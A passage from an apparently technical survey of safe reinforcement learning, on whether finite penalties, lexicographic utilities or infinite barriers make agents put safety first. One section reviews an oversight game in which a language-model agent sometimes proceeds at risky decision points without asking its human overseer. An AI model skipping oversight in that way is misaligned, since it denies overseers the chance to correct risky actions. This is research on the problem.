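With γ = 0.9, the penalty for a failure 50 steps away is discounted to half a per cent of p, so p has to be enormous to outweigh even modest rewards earned before the failure. This conflicts with one of the remedies from the previous section. Laroche and colleagues got rid of attractors by lowering γ to 0.4, but at that value the threshold for T_f = 10 is nearly 40,000.

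Massiani and colleagues recommend penalising the earliest state from which failure is unavoidable. If the designer penalises the robot for going over the edge of the shelf rather than for hitting the floor, T_f drops to 0 and the threshold falls too. But the designer then has to know where the kernel ends, which is usually unknown.

The threshold is only an upper bound in general, but on the shelf it is exact. The example runs in continuous time, and a reward t seconds away counts e^{−t/τ} times its face value, so τ measures how far ahead the agent looks. To make failure tempting, the paper gives the robot −1 per second on the shelf, 0 at the far end and +1 per second while it falls. For a shelf of length L and a robot of speed v, the smallest safe penalty is

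$$p^{*}=\tau\left(2-e^{-L/(v\tau)}\right)e^{T_f/\tau}-\tau .$$

With L = 1, v = 0.2 and a fall of one second, p has to exceed 59 for τ = 0.2, but only 4.3 for τ = 2 and 5.4 for τ = 10. The threshold rises again because a far-sighted robot at the edge counts the full negative reward of the five-second drive to the other end, which makes jumping more attractive. Looking further ahead therefore lowers the threshold only up to a point if safe behaviour itself brings negative reward.

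The choice of task reward can matter even more. The paper's other example is a simplified satellite with a thruster, which fails if it crashes or drifts out of radio range. Massiani and colleagues solved it numerically on a grid of 401 × 301 states with γ = 0.6. When the only reward was 1 for reaching the equilibrium orbit, any penalty above zero was enough, because a satellite that is going to fail never collects the reward. Two other rewards, both of about 1 per step, needed much larger penalties. The first rewarded the satellite for being near the right distance, whatever its speed. It needed a penalty of 111, because a satellite speeding past on its way to failure also earned reward. The second punished high speed and use of the thruster, including in states from which the satellite could still be saved, and needed a penalty of 136.

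At the other extreme, when there is no task reward, any positive penalty is large enough. The resulting values are 0 inside the kernel and negative outside it. This is the case for a safety subagent that learns alone, as if it controlled every action. Its values mark the edge of the kernel whatever the size of p, but p still determines whether those values affect the arbiter's choices.

The theorem assumes exact optimisation as well as deterministic dynamics. On randomness, Massiani and colleagues cite their Remark 5, but it covers random policies rather than random environments. The zero-risk problem is an ordinary MDP confined to the viability kernel, so it always has a deterministic optimal policy and randomised policies can be ignored. For random environments, they expect, without proof, that the results carry over if the viability kernel is replaced with the invariance kernel, the set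 of states from which the agent can stay safe whatever disturbances occur. Where the invariance kernel is empty, they expect penalties to harm optimality.

The bridge shows that the formula, at least, cannot carry over unchanged. Its task rewards lie between 0 and 10 and a fall happens at once, so a designer who ignored chance would multiply the top row of the table by 10 and get a penalty of 21. An agent at B would still cross, because it takes a penalty of 44.2 to deter it. The agent crosses because the bridge usually holds. If the bridge were certain to collapse, crossing would never earn anything and no penalty would be needed.

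### A cost for every step after failure

Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, derive almost the same threshold with simpler algebra. Their example is a car that is heading for a pedestrian too fast for the brakes to help. They call such a state irrecoverable and assume that a violation follows it within H\* steps, which corresponds to T_f. In place of a single penalty, the agent stays in the violating state for ever and receives −C on every step. According to their lemma, every safe action has a higher value than every unsafe one if

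$$C>\frac{r_{\max}-r_{\min}}{\gamma^{H^*}}-r_{\max}.$$

An unsafe action earns at most r_max for H\* steps and then −C for ever. A safe action earns at least r_min for ever. If we write both as discounted sums and multiply them by 1 − γ, the safe action wins when

$$r_{\min}>\big(1-\gamma^{H^*}\big)\,r_{\max}-\gamma^{H^*}C,$$

and rearranging gives the lemma.

Receiving −C forever is worth −C/(1 − γ), so the two thresholds can be compared. For γ = 0.9, H\* = 10 and rewards between 0 and 1, C has to exceed 1.87, which is equivalent to a single penalty of 18.7. The formula of Massiani and colleagues gave 22.9. Most of the difference seems to come from a counting error. H\* is counted from the irrecoverable state, but the agent takes the unsafe action one step earlier, so it can collect H\* + 1 rewards before the penalties begin. With H\* + 1 in the exponent, the single penalty is 21.9. The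 remaining difference of 1 comes from a reward that Massiani and colleagues allow for at the moment of failure.

The algorithm built on the lemma learns a set of models that predict the next state and uses them to simulate short trajectories, 10 steps long in the experiments. After each episode it recalculates C from the smallest and largest rewards seen so far. Thomas and colleagues tested it with γ = 0.99 on four simulated robots (a hopper, a cheetah, an ant and a humanoid). A violation meant falling over or, for the cheetah, touching the ground with its head. They removed the bonus for staying upright that three of the tasks normally include, because it would have put safety into the task reward. Over five runs per method, the algorithm earned at least as much reward as four model-free safe-learning methods, with a fraction of their violations. With C = 0, the same algorithm learned about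 as quickly but had more violations.

That is a good result, but some violations remained, and the lemma does not fully explain it. When Thomas and colleagues fixed C by hand, larger values led to fewer violations and slower gains in reward. In the theory, every C above the threshold has the same optimal policies, so a difference among such values can only come from the learning process. *Safety Optimized Reinforcement Learning via Multi-Objective Policy Optimization* (2024) has a similar mismatch. It scales up the reward for safe behaviour until staying safe for ever is worth more than the best trajectory with a violation. Any positive margin should be enough, yet the paper treats the margin as a tunable parameter, with values near zero favouring performance over a low failure rate.

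The program also departs from the theory in two ways. First, Thomas and colleagues' theorem for learned models requires the agent to consider a set of possible next states that always includes the true one, and to plan for the worst of them. In practice they used the average prediction, because planning for the worst made the agent too cautious to explore. Second, the underlying learning method, soft actor-critic, gives the agent a bonus for acting randomly. *Viability of Future Actions* (2025) extends the theorem of Massiani and colleagues to agents of this kind. These agents give every action some probability, so a finite penalty cannot make them perfectly safe. The paper proves instead that for any δ above zero, a large enough penalty makes the optimal policy δ-safe, which allows a small probability of unsafe actions.

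An appendix sketches how the lemma might extend to random dynamics. There, an action counts as safe if the agent can afterwards keep the probability of a violation below some level ℓ. Any other action is assumed to lead to a violation within H steps with probability at least q. The lower bound on C then has qγ^H − ℓ in its denominator, so q must be clearly larger than ℓ. But the appendix also notes that q cannot exceed ℓ. This makes the denominator negative, and no positive C satisfies the inequality for a task with positive rewards. The underlying problem is that a penalty cannot reliably separate an action whose risk is just under ℓ from one whose risk is just over it if the riskier action earns more reward. The sketch would work if every action's risk were either below ℓ or well above it.

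### Putting a number on chance

In *ROSARL*, Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023) build such a gap into the formula. They consider undiscounted tasks in which every run ends in either an acceptable state or an unsafe one. They call a policy safe if it has the lowest achievable probability of an unsafe ending from every state. This definition requires zero risk where that is possible and resembles lexicographic priority elsewhere.

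Two properties of the environment enter the formula. The diameter D is the largest expected number of steps to the end of a run, over all starting states and all policies that are sure to finish. Controllability, written κ here, measures how much the agent's choices affect safety. For each pair of policies, one finds the state in which their probabilities of a safe ending differ most, and κ is the smallest such difference over all pairs. If the reward for an unsafe ending is below

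$$\min\Big\{R_{\min},\ (R_{\min}-R_{\max})\frac{D}{\kappa}\Big\},$$

then, according to the theorem, every optimal policy is safe whatever the task rewards are. Nangue Tasse and colleagues call this value the Minmax penalty. It is again a ratio of gain to risk. An unsafe policy can gain at most D(R_max − R_min) in task reward, and somewhere it has at least κ more risk than a safer one.

For the bridge, κ is 0.05, because that is the only difference in risk between any two policies. The longest run goes from B back to J and then round the detour, so D is 4. With task rewards from 0 to 10, the formula gives a penalty of 10 × 4/0.05 = 800, which is 18 times the 44.2 needed with discounting. Without discounting, the bridge needs no penalty, because the detour is worth 10 and crossing only 9.5. Strictly, the theorem also requires a small deduction from the reward at each step, so that walking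 back and forth forever lowers the return.

The other half of the theorem is the claim that with any smaller penalty, the optimal policy is unsafe for all task rewards. The bridge is a counterexample because it is safe at p = 0. It is therefore better to treat the Minmax penalty as sufficient than as the exact minimum claimed in the paper. The definition of κ also causes trouble if the agent has two equally safe detours. The policies that use them differ by zero in risk, so κ is zero and the formula gives no finite penalty. Nangue Tasse and colleagues avoid this in their example by counting only the "relevant" policies. But in a large environment, many choices don't affect safety, so somebody would have to decide which policies are relevant.

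Nobody can compute κ and D for a realistic task. The algorithm instead records the lowest and highest values that the agent has estimated for any state, and uses the difference as the penalty. This amounts to setting κ to 1, as if the environment were deterministic. If the environment is stochastic, each accident pushes the lowest estimate further down, and the penalty grows over time.

Nangue Tasse and colleagues first tried this in a small grid with a patch of lava next to the start. The agent received a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and −0.1 for each step, and a random move replaced its chosen move with probability 0.25. They averaged results over 70 runs of 10,000 episodes each. Fixed penalties near 0 led to unsafe policies and penalties near 5 led to slow learning, while the estimated penalty balanced safety and learning speed well. When they varied the probability of a random move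 between 0 and 0.5, the estimate rose with it, as the theory would suggest. The failure rate rose too, since an agent that starts beside lava can't entirely prevent failures.

In a harder test, a robot in the Safety Gym simulator had to reach a goal among obstacles, and any collision ended the episode. Over ten runs, an ordinary learner and two constrained methods with their cost limit set to 0 all learned risky policies and failed fairly often. The same ordinary learner with the estimated penalty failed far less often but earned less reward. This is evidence that a penalty on the scale of the agent's own values works better than an arbitrary −1. The results don't show that the penalty eliminates risk, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that for this algorithm either, because the algorithm uses κ = 1.

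### A margin for every unsafe policy

In *The Oversight Game*, Overman and Bayati (2025) assume the gap outright. They add a layer on top of an agent whose policy is already fixed. At each step the agent either acts ("play") or defers ("ask"), and a human overseer either lets it continue ("trust") or steps in ("oversee"). The human can correct an action only if the agent has asked. Both receive the same reward, which is −p for an unsafe action, −c_ask for each question and −c_over for each act of oversight.

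The paper's assumption is a margin η, a lower bound on how much violation any policy that isn't perfectly safe must produce. A perfectly safe pair of policies loses at most c_ask + c_over on every step, or (c_ask + c_over)/(1 − γ) in total. An unsafe pair loses at least pη. Provided that a safe pair exists, every optimal pair is therefore safe if

$$p>\frac{c_{\text{ask}}+c_{\text{over}}}{(1-\gamma)\,\eta}.$$

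The numerator contains only costs the designer chose, because the shared reward leaves out the original task. This removes the competition between safety and task reward that makes the bridge difficult. The theorem does not guarantee safety if the designer later adds a task subagent's reward.

The margin is a reasonable assumption for deterministic policies in a finite problem, because there are finitely many of them and η can be the smallest positive risk among them. The assumption fails for policies that randomise, since they can choose the unsafe action with arbitrarily small probability. The optimal policy can always be deterministic, so this failure matters mainly for the policies in the experiments, which randomise throughout training.

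In one experiment, Overman and Bayati trained a base policy to reach a goal on a 10 × 12 grid, then put lava in three places on its route. The overseer knew only which moves would avoid the lava, and picked one of these at random. With penalties of 0.1 for asking, 0.1 for overseeing and 50 for a violation, violations fell from about 15 per cent to zero within 2,500 training iterations. The agent ended up asking on 28 per cent of steps, down from about half. If the game used the same discount factor as the base policy, 0.99, the formula requires a safety penalty of 20/η, so 50 is enough only if every unsafe policy has an η of at least 0.4. A policy that touches the lava in one run out of ten would require a penalty of 200. The experiment may therefore have succeeded without the theorem's guarantee. Each measurement averaged 50 runs, and an agent that failed in one run out of 20 would have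 no failures in 50 runs about one time in 13, so the zeros are convincing only because they persisted across measurements.

In another experiment, two copies of a 30-billion-parameter language model played the agent and the human in 144 scenarios about using software tools, such as giving guests access to a smart lock. After training on 114 of these, the agent asked at 99.4 per cent of risky decision points in the other 30, and the simulated human stepped in at 99.8 per cent. At safe points the rates were 3.9 and 2.7 per cent. The models had learned when to be cautious, but the agent still went ahead without asking at about six in a thousand risky decision points.

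### What the designer has to know

The four results bound the same ratio with different quantities.

| Result | Bound on the gain | Bound on the risk | Random outcomes | Safe from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Massiani and colleagues | Rewards until failure, minus the worst safe value | γ^{T_f} | No | Every state in the kernel |
| Thomas and colleagues | Highest reward until the violation, against the lowest for ever | γ^{H\*} | No, apart from a sketch | Every safe state |
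| Nangue Tasse and colleagues | D(R_max − R_min) | κ | Yes | Every state |
| Overman and Bayati | (c_ask + c_over)/(1 − γ) | η | Yes | The start state |

The bounds on task reward are the easiest to obtain, at least when the same person writes the task reward and the penalty. When different teams supply the subagents, the penalty must account for the largest reward that any of them might use. Thomas and colleagues and Nangue Tasse and colleagues estimate the bounds from experience, so the penalty may be too small the first time the agent receives a reward larger than any it has seen. Clipping every task reward to a fixed range would prevent this, but it would also change the task.

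The time to failure depends on the physics, and engineers can often estimate it fairly well. Thomas and colleagues note that a driver never needs to look further ahead than the time it takes to stop the car. Smooth mathematical models can overstate the time to failure. A standard model of walking, for example, implies that a robot close to the edge of the kernel could take infinitely many steps to fall over. Massiani and colleagues think a modest bound is realistic even where the model has none, because in numerical studies of legged robots, a robot that could avoid falling could always stop within two steps. An error in this bound changes the required penalty substantially when the agent is short-sighted. At γ = 0.9, each extra step to failure adds about 11 per cent to the penalty, and ten extra steps nearly triple it.

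The penalty has to be large enough for the least risky unsafe action in the environment, and the risk of that action is the hardest to estimate because it causes the fewest accidents. If the bridge gives way once in a hundred crossings instead of once in twenty, the threshold at J rises from 10 to 90 and the threshold at B from 44.2 to 261. A designer who has watched 100 crossings without a fall cannot rule out a risk of 1 per cent, because a bridge with that risk survives 100 crossings more than a third of the time. If the risk can be arbitrarily close to zero, no finite penalty covers every case.

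A designer can get around all three unknowns by continually raising the penalty. *The Weakest Link* (2026), which trains language models to reason within a cost limit, proves that penalties growing without limit enforce a worst-case constraint, provided that some policy satisfies the constraint and has a finite value. The designer then needs to know only that such a policy exists. But the proof concerns the limit as the penalty p grows, and it does not identify a finite p that is large enough. Very large penalties can also make the values harder to learn.

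## When is no finite penalty large enough?

On the bridge, the required penalty grows without limit as the chance of a fall shrinks. Let q be the probability that the bridge gives way, which has been 0.05 so far. From the junction, J, stepping onto the bridge and crossing has a task value of 9(1 − q) and a safety value of −0.9qp. The detour is still worth 8.1, so the agent takes it when

$$9(1-q)-0.9\,qp<8.1,\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad p>\frac{1}{q}-10.$$

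By the same reasoning, an agent that is already on the bridge, at B, turns back when p is above 2.71/q − 10.

| Chance of a fall, q | Penalty needed at J | Penalty needed at B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 10 | 44.2 |
| 0.01 | 90 | 261 |
| 0.001 | 990 | 2,700 |
| 0.000001 | 999,990 | 2,709,990 |

A stronger bridge needs a larger penalty because the agent gives up nearly the same reward by taking the detour however strong the bridge is, while the expected penalty shrinks with q. Solving the inequality for q shows that the agent crosses whenever q is below 1/(p + 10). With a penalty of a million, it still crosses any bridge that fails less than about once in a million crossings. A zero-risk constraint forbids the crossing, although many engineers would accept that risk.

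Large task rewards have the same effect. If a parcel is worth R by either route, the threshold at J is R(0.1/q − 1). At q = 0.05 the threshold is R, so a customer who can offer any price can offer enough to send the robot over the bridge. Capping task rewards solves that problem, but the threshold still depends on q. With R = 1,000 and q = 0.001, the penalty has to exceed 99,000.

Delay works like a small probability, which is why the finite threshold of Massiani and colleagues depends on a longest time to failure.

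### Preferences that one number cannot express

*Beyond Scalar Rewards* derives a general version of this limit from axioms about preferences, without reference to any particular environment. It builds on the expected utility theory of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern (1947). Their theory concerns an agent that chooses between lotteries, where a lottery gives each possible outcome a probability. Crossing the bridge, for example, is a lottery with a 95 per cent chance of a delivery and a 5 per cent chance of a fall. The theory has four axioms:

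- **Completeness.** Given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent.
- **Transitivity.** If the agent ranks X at least as high as Y, and Y at least as high as Z, it ranks X at least as high as Z.
- **Independence.** If the agent prefers X to Y, it also prefers a coin toss between X and Z to the same coin toss between Y and Z, whatever the coin's bias.
- **Continuity.** If the agent ranks X above Y and Y above Z, some mixture of X and Z is exactly as good as Y.

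Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if it ranks lotteries by the expected value of a single number, its utility. This theorem is the formal basis for giving an agent a scalar reward, one number per step.

*Beyond Scalar Rewards* then adds an outcome o† so bad that no chance of it is acceptable. Its "Safety First" axiom requires, for all lotteries X and Y that contain only safe outcomes and for every ε > 0,

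$$\varepsilon\,o^{\dagger}+(1-\varepsilon)\,X\;\prec\;Y,$$

where ≺ means "is worse than". If o† is a fall, the fastest delivery with a one-in-a-billion chance of falling ranks below the slowest delivery with no such chance.

Safety First contradicts Continuity. Continuity requires some probability α at which a gamble that gives a quick delivery with probability α, and a fall otherwise, is exactly as good as a certain slow delivery. Under Safety First, the gamble is worse than the slow delivery for every α below 1 and better at α = 1, so no α makes the two equally good. An agent with a finite penalty always has such an α. At J it is 1 − 1/(p + 10), which gets closer to 1 as p rises but never reaches it.

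Melvin Hausner showed in 1954, without assuming Continuity, that an agent that satisfies the other three axioms still ranks lotteries by expected utility, but its utility is a list of numbers, which it compares lexicographically. His theorem does not give the length of the list, but *Beyond Scalar Rewards* proves that two numbers are enough if the agent follows Safety First, satisfies Continuity among safe lotteries and cares about at least some differences between safe outcomes. A safe outcome then has utility (0, u′), where u′ is its ordinary task utility, and an unsafe outcome has utility (−1, 0).

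Averaged over a lottery, the first number is minus the probability of an unsafe outcome, and the second is the expected task utility, with unsafe outcomes counted as zero. From J, the detour has the pair (0, 8.1) and crossing has the pair (−q, 9(1 − q)). The detour ranks higher for every q above zero, without anyone having to set a penalty.

Agents usually act over many steps, so the paper also assumes that past events do not affect how the agent ranks future ones. If an ordinary event e comes before a sequence of events τ, the utility of the whole is then

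$$u(e\cdot\tau)=\big(u_1(\tau),\ (1+u_1(\tau))\,r(e)+\gamma(e)\,u_2(\tau)\big).$$

The first component includes the chance of a future violation without discounting it. The factor 1 + u₁(τ) is the probability that the rest of the run is safe, so the reward r(e) counts only if the run ends safely. The summing arbiter, by contrast, discounts the violation and still counts the reward the agent earned before it.

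The paper illustrates the rule with a four-step planning problem. Leaving a green, red or blue state has a 0.1 probability of an unsafe event, and grey states give rewards, which are higher on the right. From the green state, the agent goes left because that is safer, and gives up the higher reward. From the red state, both directions are equally safe, so it goes right. An agent with a fixed penalty could make the same two choices, but it would also go right from the green state if the reward on the right were large enough.

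### One problem at a time

The finite thresholds of the previous section are compatible with the axioms because the axioms apply to every conceivable lottery, including bridges with every possible q, while an agent in a particular decision problem can choose from only some of them. If the problem is finite, some finite penalty always reproduces strict priority for safety.

The proof is short. With S states and A actions, there are at most A^S deterministic policies. Let V(π) be the task value of policy π from the start state, and let ρ(π) be its discounted risk, which is the safety subagent's value divided by −p. Let π\* be the lexicographic choice, the policy with the highest task value among those with the lowest risk. A riskier policy π scores less than π\* in the sum when

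$$p>\frac{V(\pi)-V(\pi^{*})}{\rho(\pi)-\rho(\pi^{*})}.$$

There are finitely many ratios, and each is finite because its denominator is above zero. Any positive p above the largest ratio makes every riskier policy suboptimal. Policies with the lowest risk all have the same expected penalty, so the task value decides among them, as lexicographic priority requires. If the agent can start in any state, the designer uses the largest ratio across all starting states.

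The argument also holds for randomised policies, even though there are infinitely many of them and their risk can be arbitrarily close to the minimum, because their gain shrinks along with their risk. An agent that steps onto the bridge with probability θ and then crosses gains 0.45θ and adds 0.045θ of discounted risk, so the ratio of gain to added risk is 10 for every θ > 0. In general, a randomised policy's task value and risk are the same weighted averages of those of deterministic policies. Its total is therefore an average of their totals and cannot exceed the highest. This proof bounds the ratio, whereas the margin that Overman and Bayati assume fails for randomised policies because it bounds only the risk.

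Each finite problem has a sufficient penalty, but no single penalty is sufficient for all of them. Any penalty p fails on a bridge with q below 1/(p + 10). *Beyond Scalar Rewards* accepts that a scalar reward may suffice when the environment is known and fixed. A designer can therefore use a penalty after measuring the one bridge a robot will ever meet, but a manufacturer that must fix the reward before knowing where its robots will work cannot choose a penalty that is sufficient for every bridge.

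The proof depends on the problem being finite. Suppose a robot can choose any speed v between 0 and 1, gains v in task value, and injures someone with probability v². With a penalty of p per injury, its expected total is v − pv², which is highest at v = 1/(2p) for any p of at least 0.5. The robot therefore moves at every finite penalty, with a 1/(4p²) chance of injuring someone, even though standing still carries no risk. No finite penalty is large enough because the ratio of gain to risk, 1/v, has no upper limit as v approaches 0. If the robot can only choose speeds in steps of 0.01, any penalty above 100 makes it stand still.

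The proof gives priority to the policy with the lowest *discounted* risk, which may not be the one with the lowest probability of a violation, and no penalty can correct this mismatch. Suppose γ is 0.9 and the agent must choose between a 1 per cent chance of an immediate violation and a certain violation 66 steps later. The discounted risks are 0.01 and about 0.001, so the agent chooses the certain violation, and raising p strengthens that preference. The safety component in *Beyond Scalar Rewards* is undiscounted, so it ranks the 1 per cent chance higher, which is more sensible. The mismatch disappears when a riskless policy exists, because a policy's discounted risk is zero exactly when its probability of a violation is zero.

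### Why penalties fail for risk budgets

A risk budget defeats penalties even in a tiny finite problem with known probabilities. Massiani and colleagues give an example with two main states, a discount factor of 0.1 and a budget of 0.01. The agent can stay in the safe state and earn nothing, or move to the failure state, which earns 1 and costs p one step later. If it moves with probability θ, its discounted risk is 0.1θ and its total value is

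$$0.1\,\theta\,(1-0.1\,p).$$

The best policy within the budget has θ = 0.1. (This treats the move as a single choice. If the agent could choose again at every step, the best θ would be about 0.09.) The penalised agent does something else for almost every p:

| Penalty | What the agent prefers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| p < 10 | θ = 1 | It always fails |
| p = 10 | Every θ equally | Anything from no risk to certain failure |
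| p > 10 | θ = 0 | It never uses the permitted risk |

The right policy is optimal only at p = 10, where it ties with all the others, as it did on the bridge. The formula for the total doesn't include the budget. If the designer raised the budget to 0.05, the best θ within it would rise to 0.5, but the penalised agent would still have the same tied policies.

This can be surprising because constrained MDPs have strong duality, or a zero duality gap, which seems to guarantee that the right penalty solves the problem. The bridge with q = 0.05 and a budget of 0.02 falls per run shows what strong duality does guarantee. Under J, the budget permits a discounted risk of 0.9 × 0.02 = 0.018. For any p, the task value of a policy within the budget is at most the highest total the arbiter can get plus 0.018p, because such a policy incurs at most 0.018p in expected penalties.

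With p = 5 the bound is 8.325 + 0.09 = 8.415, and with p = 20 it is 8.1 + 0.36 = 8.46. The bound is lowest at p = 10, where it is 8.1 + 0.18 = 8.28. This equals the task value of the policy from the first section that takes the bridge 40 per cent of the time, so the duality gap is zero.

But the equality of these two numbers doesn't determine which policy is learned. The 40 per cent policy is still tied with the one that always crosses, which falls two and a half times as often as the budget allows, so an algorithm that only maximises the total could learn either. Massiani and colleagues point out that algorithms which adjust the penalty during learning typically rely on the assumption that the policy they find meets the budget. A zero-risk constraint avoids this problem because, once the penalty exceeds the threshold, every unsafe policy scores strictly less than the best safe one.

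The axioms also help explain why budgets are harder. According to *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, a constrained MDP violates Independence as well as Continuity. On the bridge, a designer with a budget of 0.02 prefers the detour to crossing, because crossing breaks the limit. But this preference reverses if we mix each option with the detour, so that the agent follows the original option 40 per cent of the time and takes the detour otherwise. The mixture with crossing is within the budget and earns 8.28, compared with 8.1 from always taking the detour.

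The best action under a budget can also depend on where other runs start. If only 40 per cent of runs start at J and the rest carry no risk, the agent can cross every time it is at J and still average 0.02 falls per run. A lexicographic agent needs neither randomness nor knowledge of the starting states. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* proves that, in a finite problem, a single deterministic policy is best from every state. This theorem requires discounting in every component, but the safety component described above has none. If runs have a fixed last step and the state includes the number of steps left, working backwards from the end gives the same conclusion without discounting.

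### Constraints about what must eventually happen

A designer may also want certainty about requirements other than safety, such as that a robot eventually reaches a charger or keeps returning to a checkpoint for ever. These are examples of ω-regular (omega-regular) constraints, a broad class of conditions on infinite runs that a finite-state machine can check. Zeitler, Miller and colleagues (2024) study how to maximise discounted reward while satisfying such a constraint with probability one in *Optimizing Rewards while meeting ω-regular Constraints*.

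For pure safety constraints, Miller and colleagues showed that if some policy is certain to stay safe, the scalar reward can be reshaped so that its optimal policy is safe and has the highest task value of any safe policy. This agrees with the finite-policy argument. The result does not extend to requirements that something eventually happen, because an optimal policy may not exist.

Their counterexample has three states. From the start, the agent can visit a second state that gives a reward of 1 and then returns it to the start, or it can move to a goal, where it remains for ever and earns nothing. The constraint is that it must eventually reach the goal. An agent that makes k visits before leaving earns

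$$\frac{\gamma\,(1-\gamma^{2k})}{1-\gamma^{2}}.$$

With γ = 0.9, the discounted return is 0.9 for one visit, 4.16 for ten and 4.73 for thirty. The upper limit is 4.74, but an agent can earn that only by never leaving, which breaks the constraint. For every permitted policy, a better permitted policy leaves later. An ordinary penalty doesn't help here because, unlike with a fall, there is no particular step at which the agent has definitely broken the constraint.

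Zeitler and colleagues prove that an agent can nevertheless satisfy the constraint with probability exactly one and come as close as desired to the reward limit. The agent stays in states from which it can still satisfy the constraint with certainty. Within these, it follows the policy with the highest reward for k steps and then switches to one that is certain to satisfy the constraint. If rewards lie between 0 and r_max, the loss in reward is at most r_max γ^{k+1}/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.9 and a largest reward of 1, switching after 50 steps loses at most 0.046. Given a full description of the MDP, a computer can find such a policy in polynomial time.

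They also reduce the problem to one with a finite penalty. The agent has a deadline and incurs the penalty if it has not registered success by then. From a certain step onwards, each visit to a target state registers success with a small probability, so an agent that keeps returning will almost certainly succeed before a late enough deadline. The theorem covers policies that stop keeping track of time after k steps. Its proof uses the smallest non-zero probability of any path of a given length to put a lower bound on how often a policy that breaks the constraint incurs the penalty, so the designer again needs to know something like q.

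In their experiments, Zeitler and colleagues used the penalty r_max/((1 − γ)γ^T), which requires no such knowledge, for episodes of at most T steps. After T steps of discounting, this penalty equals the most reward that any run could earn. It is large enough if an unsafe policy is certain to fail, but deterring a policy that fails with probability q could require a penalty up to 1/q times as large.

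The penalty still worked well with one learning algorithm, proximal policy optimisation. In three simulated scenarios, one or two aircraft followed a leader, earned reward for using an experimental controller, and had to reach a target region without coming too close to one another. The best policies succeeded in every run of all three scenarios and collected between 53 and 89 per cent of the maximum reward. Without the penalty for missing the target, the policies with the highest reward succeeded in 2, 20 and 0 per cent of runs. If the success rates, like the training curves, average over 100 random starts, the true failure rate could still be 2 or 3 per cent. Soft actor-critic, trained on the same penalised reward, learned never to approach the target in the two-aircraft scenario, so it failed every time.

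### Is a scalar reward enough?

A broader dispute about reward depends partly on the same distinction between one problem and all problems. *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) proposes that intelligence and its abilities can be understood as serving the maximisation of reward. This claim concerns where abilities come from and does not depend on whether a reward can enforce a constraint. But Silver, Singh and colleagues also maintain that a scalar reward can represent weighted combinations of objectives, and that in principle a suitable reward can induce any behaviour.

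Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2022), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, reply that a lexicographic ordering has no scalar representation, and that a weighted sum may be unable to select some reasonable compromises, whatever the weights. Suppose a second bridge at J has a fall probability of 0.02 and a task value of 8.2. It is the best route within a fall-probability budget of 0.02 if the agent can't randomise, yet no penalty makes the agent choose it. The original bridge has a higher total when the penalty p is below 10, and the detour does when p is above 10. At exactly 10, the second bridge scores 8.02, while the other two routes score 8.1.

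A finite penalty can enforce a zero-risk constraint in one known, finite problem, so Silver and colleagues are right about that case. Vamplew and colleagues are right about a priority that must hold in every environment, because it follows from the axioms that no single finite penalty can guarantee it. Risk budgets also support Vamplew and colleagues, even within a single problem, because if the best policy within the budget has to randomise, no scalar reward can make it the only optimal policy.

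Vamplew and colleagues also argue that separate rewards let an agent adapt. Their example is a car that weighs travel time, comfort, safety and fuel. If fuel becomes expensive, a car trained on one combined reward has to learn again, whereas a car that has learned policies for several weightings can switch immediately. Having several policies would also help a robot whose designers discover that a bridge fails once in 1,000 crossings and that the penalty must therefore rise from 10 to 990, although the designers would still have to work out the new penalty.

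Learning separate rewards therefore doesn't guarantee that safety comes first. Vamplew and colleagues observe that mapping several rewards onto one number loses information, and the summing arbiter does this when it chooses an action. To put safety first in every problem, the arbiter would have to compare the safety values before it adds anything to them.

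## Can the safety subagent be given a veto instead of a weight?

An arbiter that only adds values can still put safety first if safety values can be minus infinity. At B, the summed value of crossing is then 9.5 − ∞ = −∞, so the arbiter chooses to go back however much the parcel is worth and however rarely the bridge gives way. This is consistent with the result that every finite penalty fails on some bridge, because the penalty here is infinite. But the safety subagent now has to learn whether a violation is possible at all, and the exact probability no longer matters.

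### Minus infinity in the sum

Castellano, Bazerque and Mallada (2020), in *Assured RL*, build an agent this way. Besides the reward R, the environment sends a damage signal D, which is 1 on a step with a violation and 0 on any other step. The agent maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\big(\gamma^{t}R_{t+1}+\log(1-D_{t+1})\big)\Big].$$

The logarithm of 1 is 0 and the logarithm of 0 is −∞, so a policy with any chance of a violation scores −∞. The best policy under this objective is therefore the best policy under a zero-risk constraint. However, a violation with probability zero contributes zero times infinity, which is undefined. The paper avoids this by calculating the expectation with a finite penalty and then letting the penalty grow without limit.

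The objective splits into a reward part and a safety part, which the paper calls the barrier function. Its optimal version, B\*(s, a), is 0 if the agent can take action a in state s and then avoid violations with certainty, and −∞ otherwise. On the bridge, with task values that take the barrier into account, the sums are as follows.

| State and action | Barrier B\* | Task value | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
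| J, take the detour | 0 | 8.1 | 8.1 |
| J, step onto the bridge | 0 | 6.56 | 6.56 |
| B, cross | −∞ | 9.5 | −∞ |
| B, go back | 0 | 7.29 | 7.29 |

The barrier value for stepping onto the bridge is 0 because it is calculated on the assumption that the agent will turn back. This is true here because the arbiter never chooses to cross. Separate Q-learners relied on the same assumption when it was false, which was the illusion of control. The task subagent's values must also account for the veto. If they still included crossing from B, the task subagent would value the step at 8.55, and the agent would walk back and forth between J and B for ever. Castellano and colleagues' algorithm, Assured Q-learning, prevents this by adding the barrier to the task values before finding the best action in the next state.

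The barrier part has no discount factor, so delay doesn't weaken it as it weakens a finite penalty.

### Learning where the barrier is

The barrier has its own update rule. After a step from s to s′ with damage d, the agent sets

$$B(s,a)\leftarrow B(s,a)+\log(1-d)+\max_{a'}B(s',a').$$

All entries start at 0. The rule has no learning rate and takes no averages, so the first fall permanently sets the value of crossing to −∞. If the agent keeps trying the bridge, it first falls on the twentieth crossing on average. It never crosses again after that, whereas the convergence theorem of Skalse and colleagues requires it to keep trying every action forever. The agent takes longer to find a danger that appears only after a delay, because the −∞ has to spread backwards from the violation. An action's value becomes −∞ when the action leads to a state where every action already has that value.

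Castellano, Min and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Act Safely with Limited Exposure and Almost Sure Certainty*, bound the time this takes. They assume a simulator that can start from any state. The expected number of samples until the agent has found every unsafe action is at most

$$(L+1)\,\frac{SA}{\rho}\,\log(SA+1),$$

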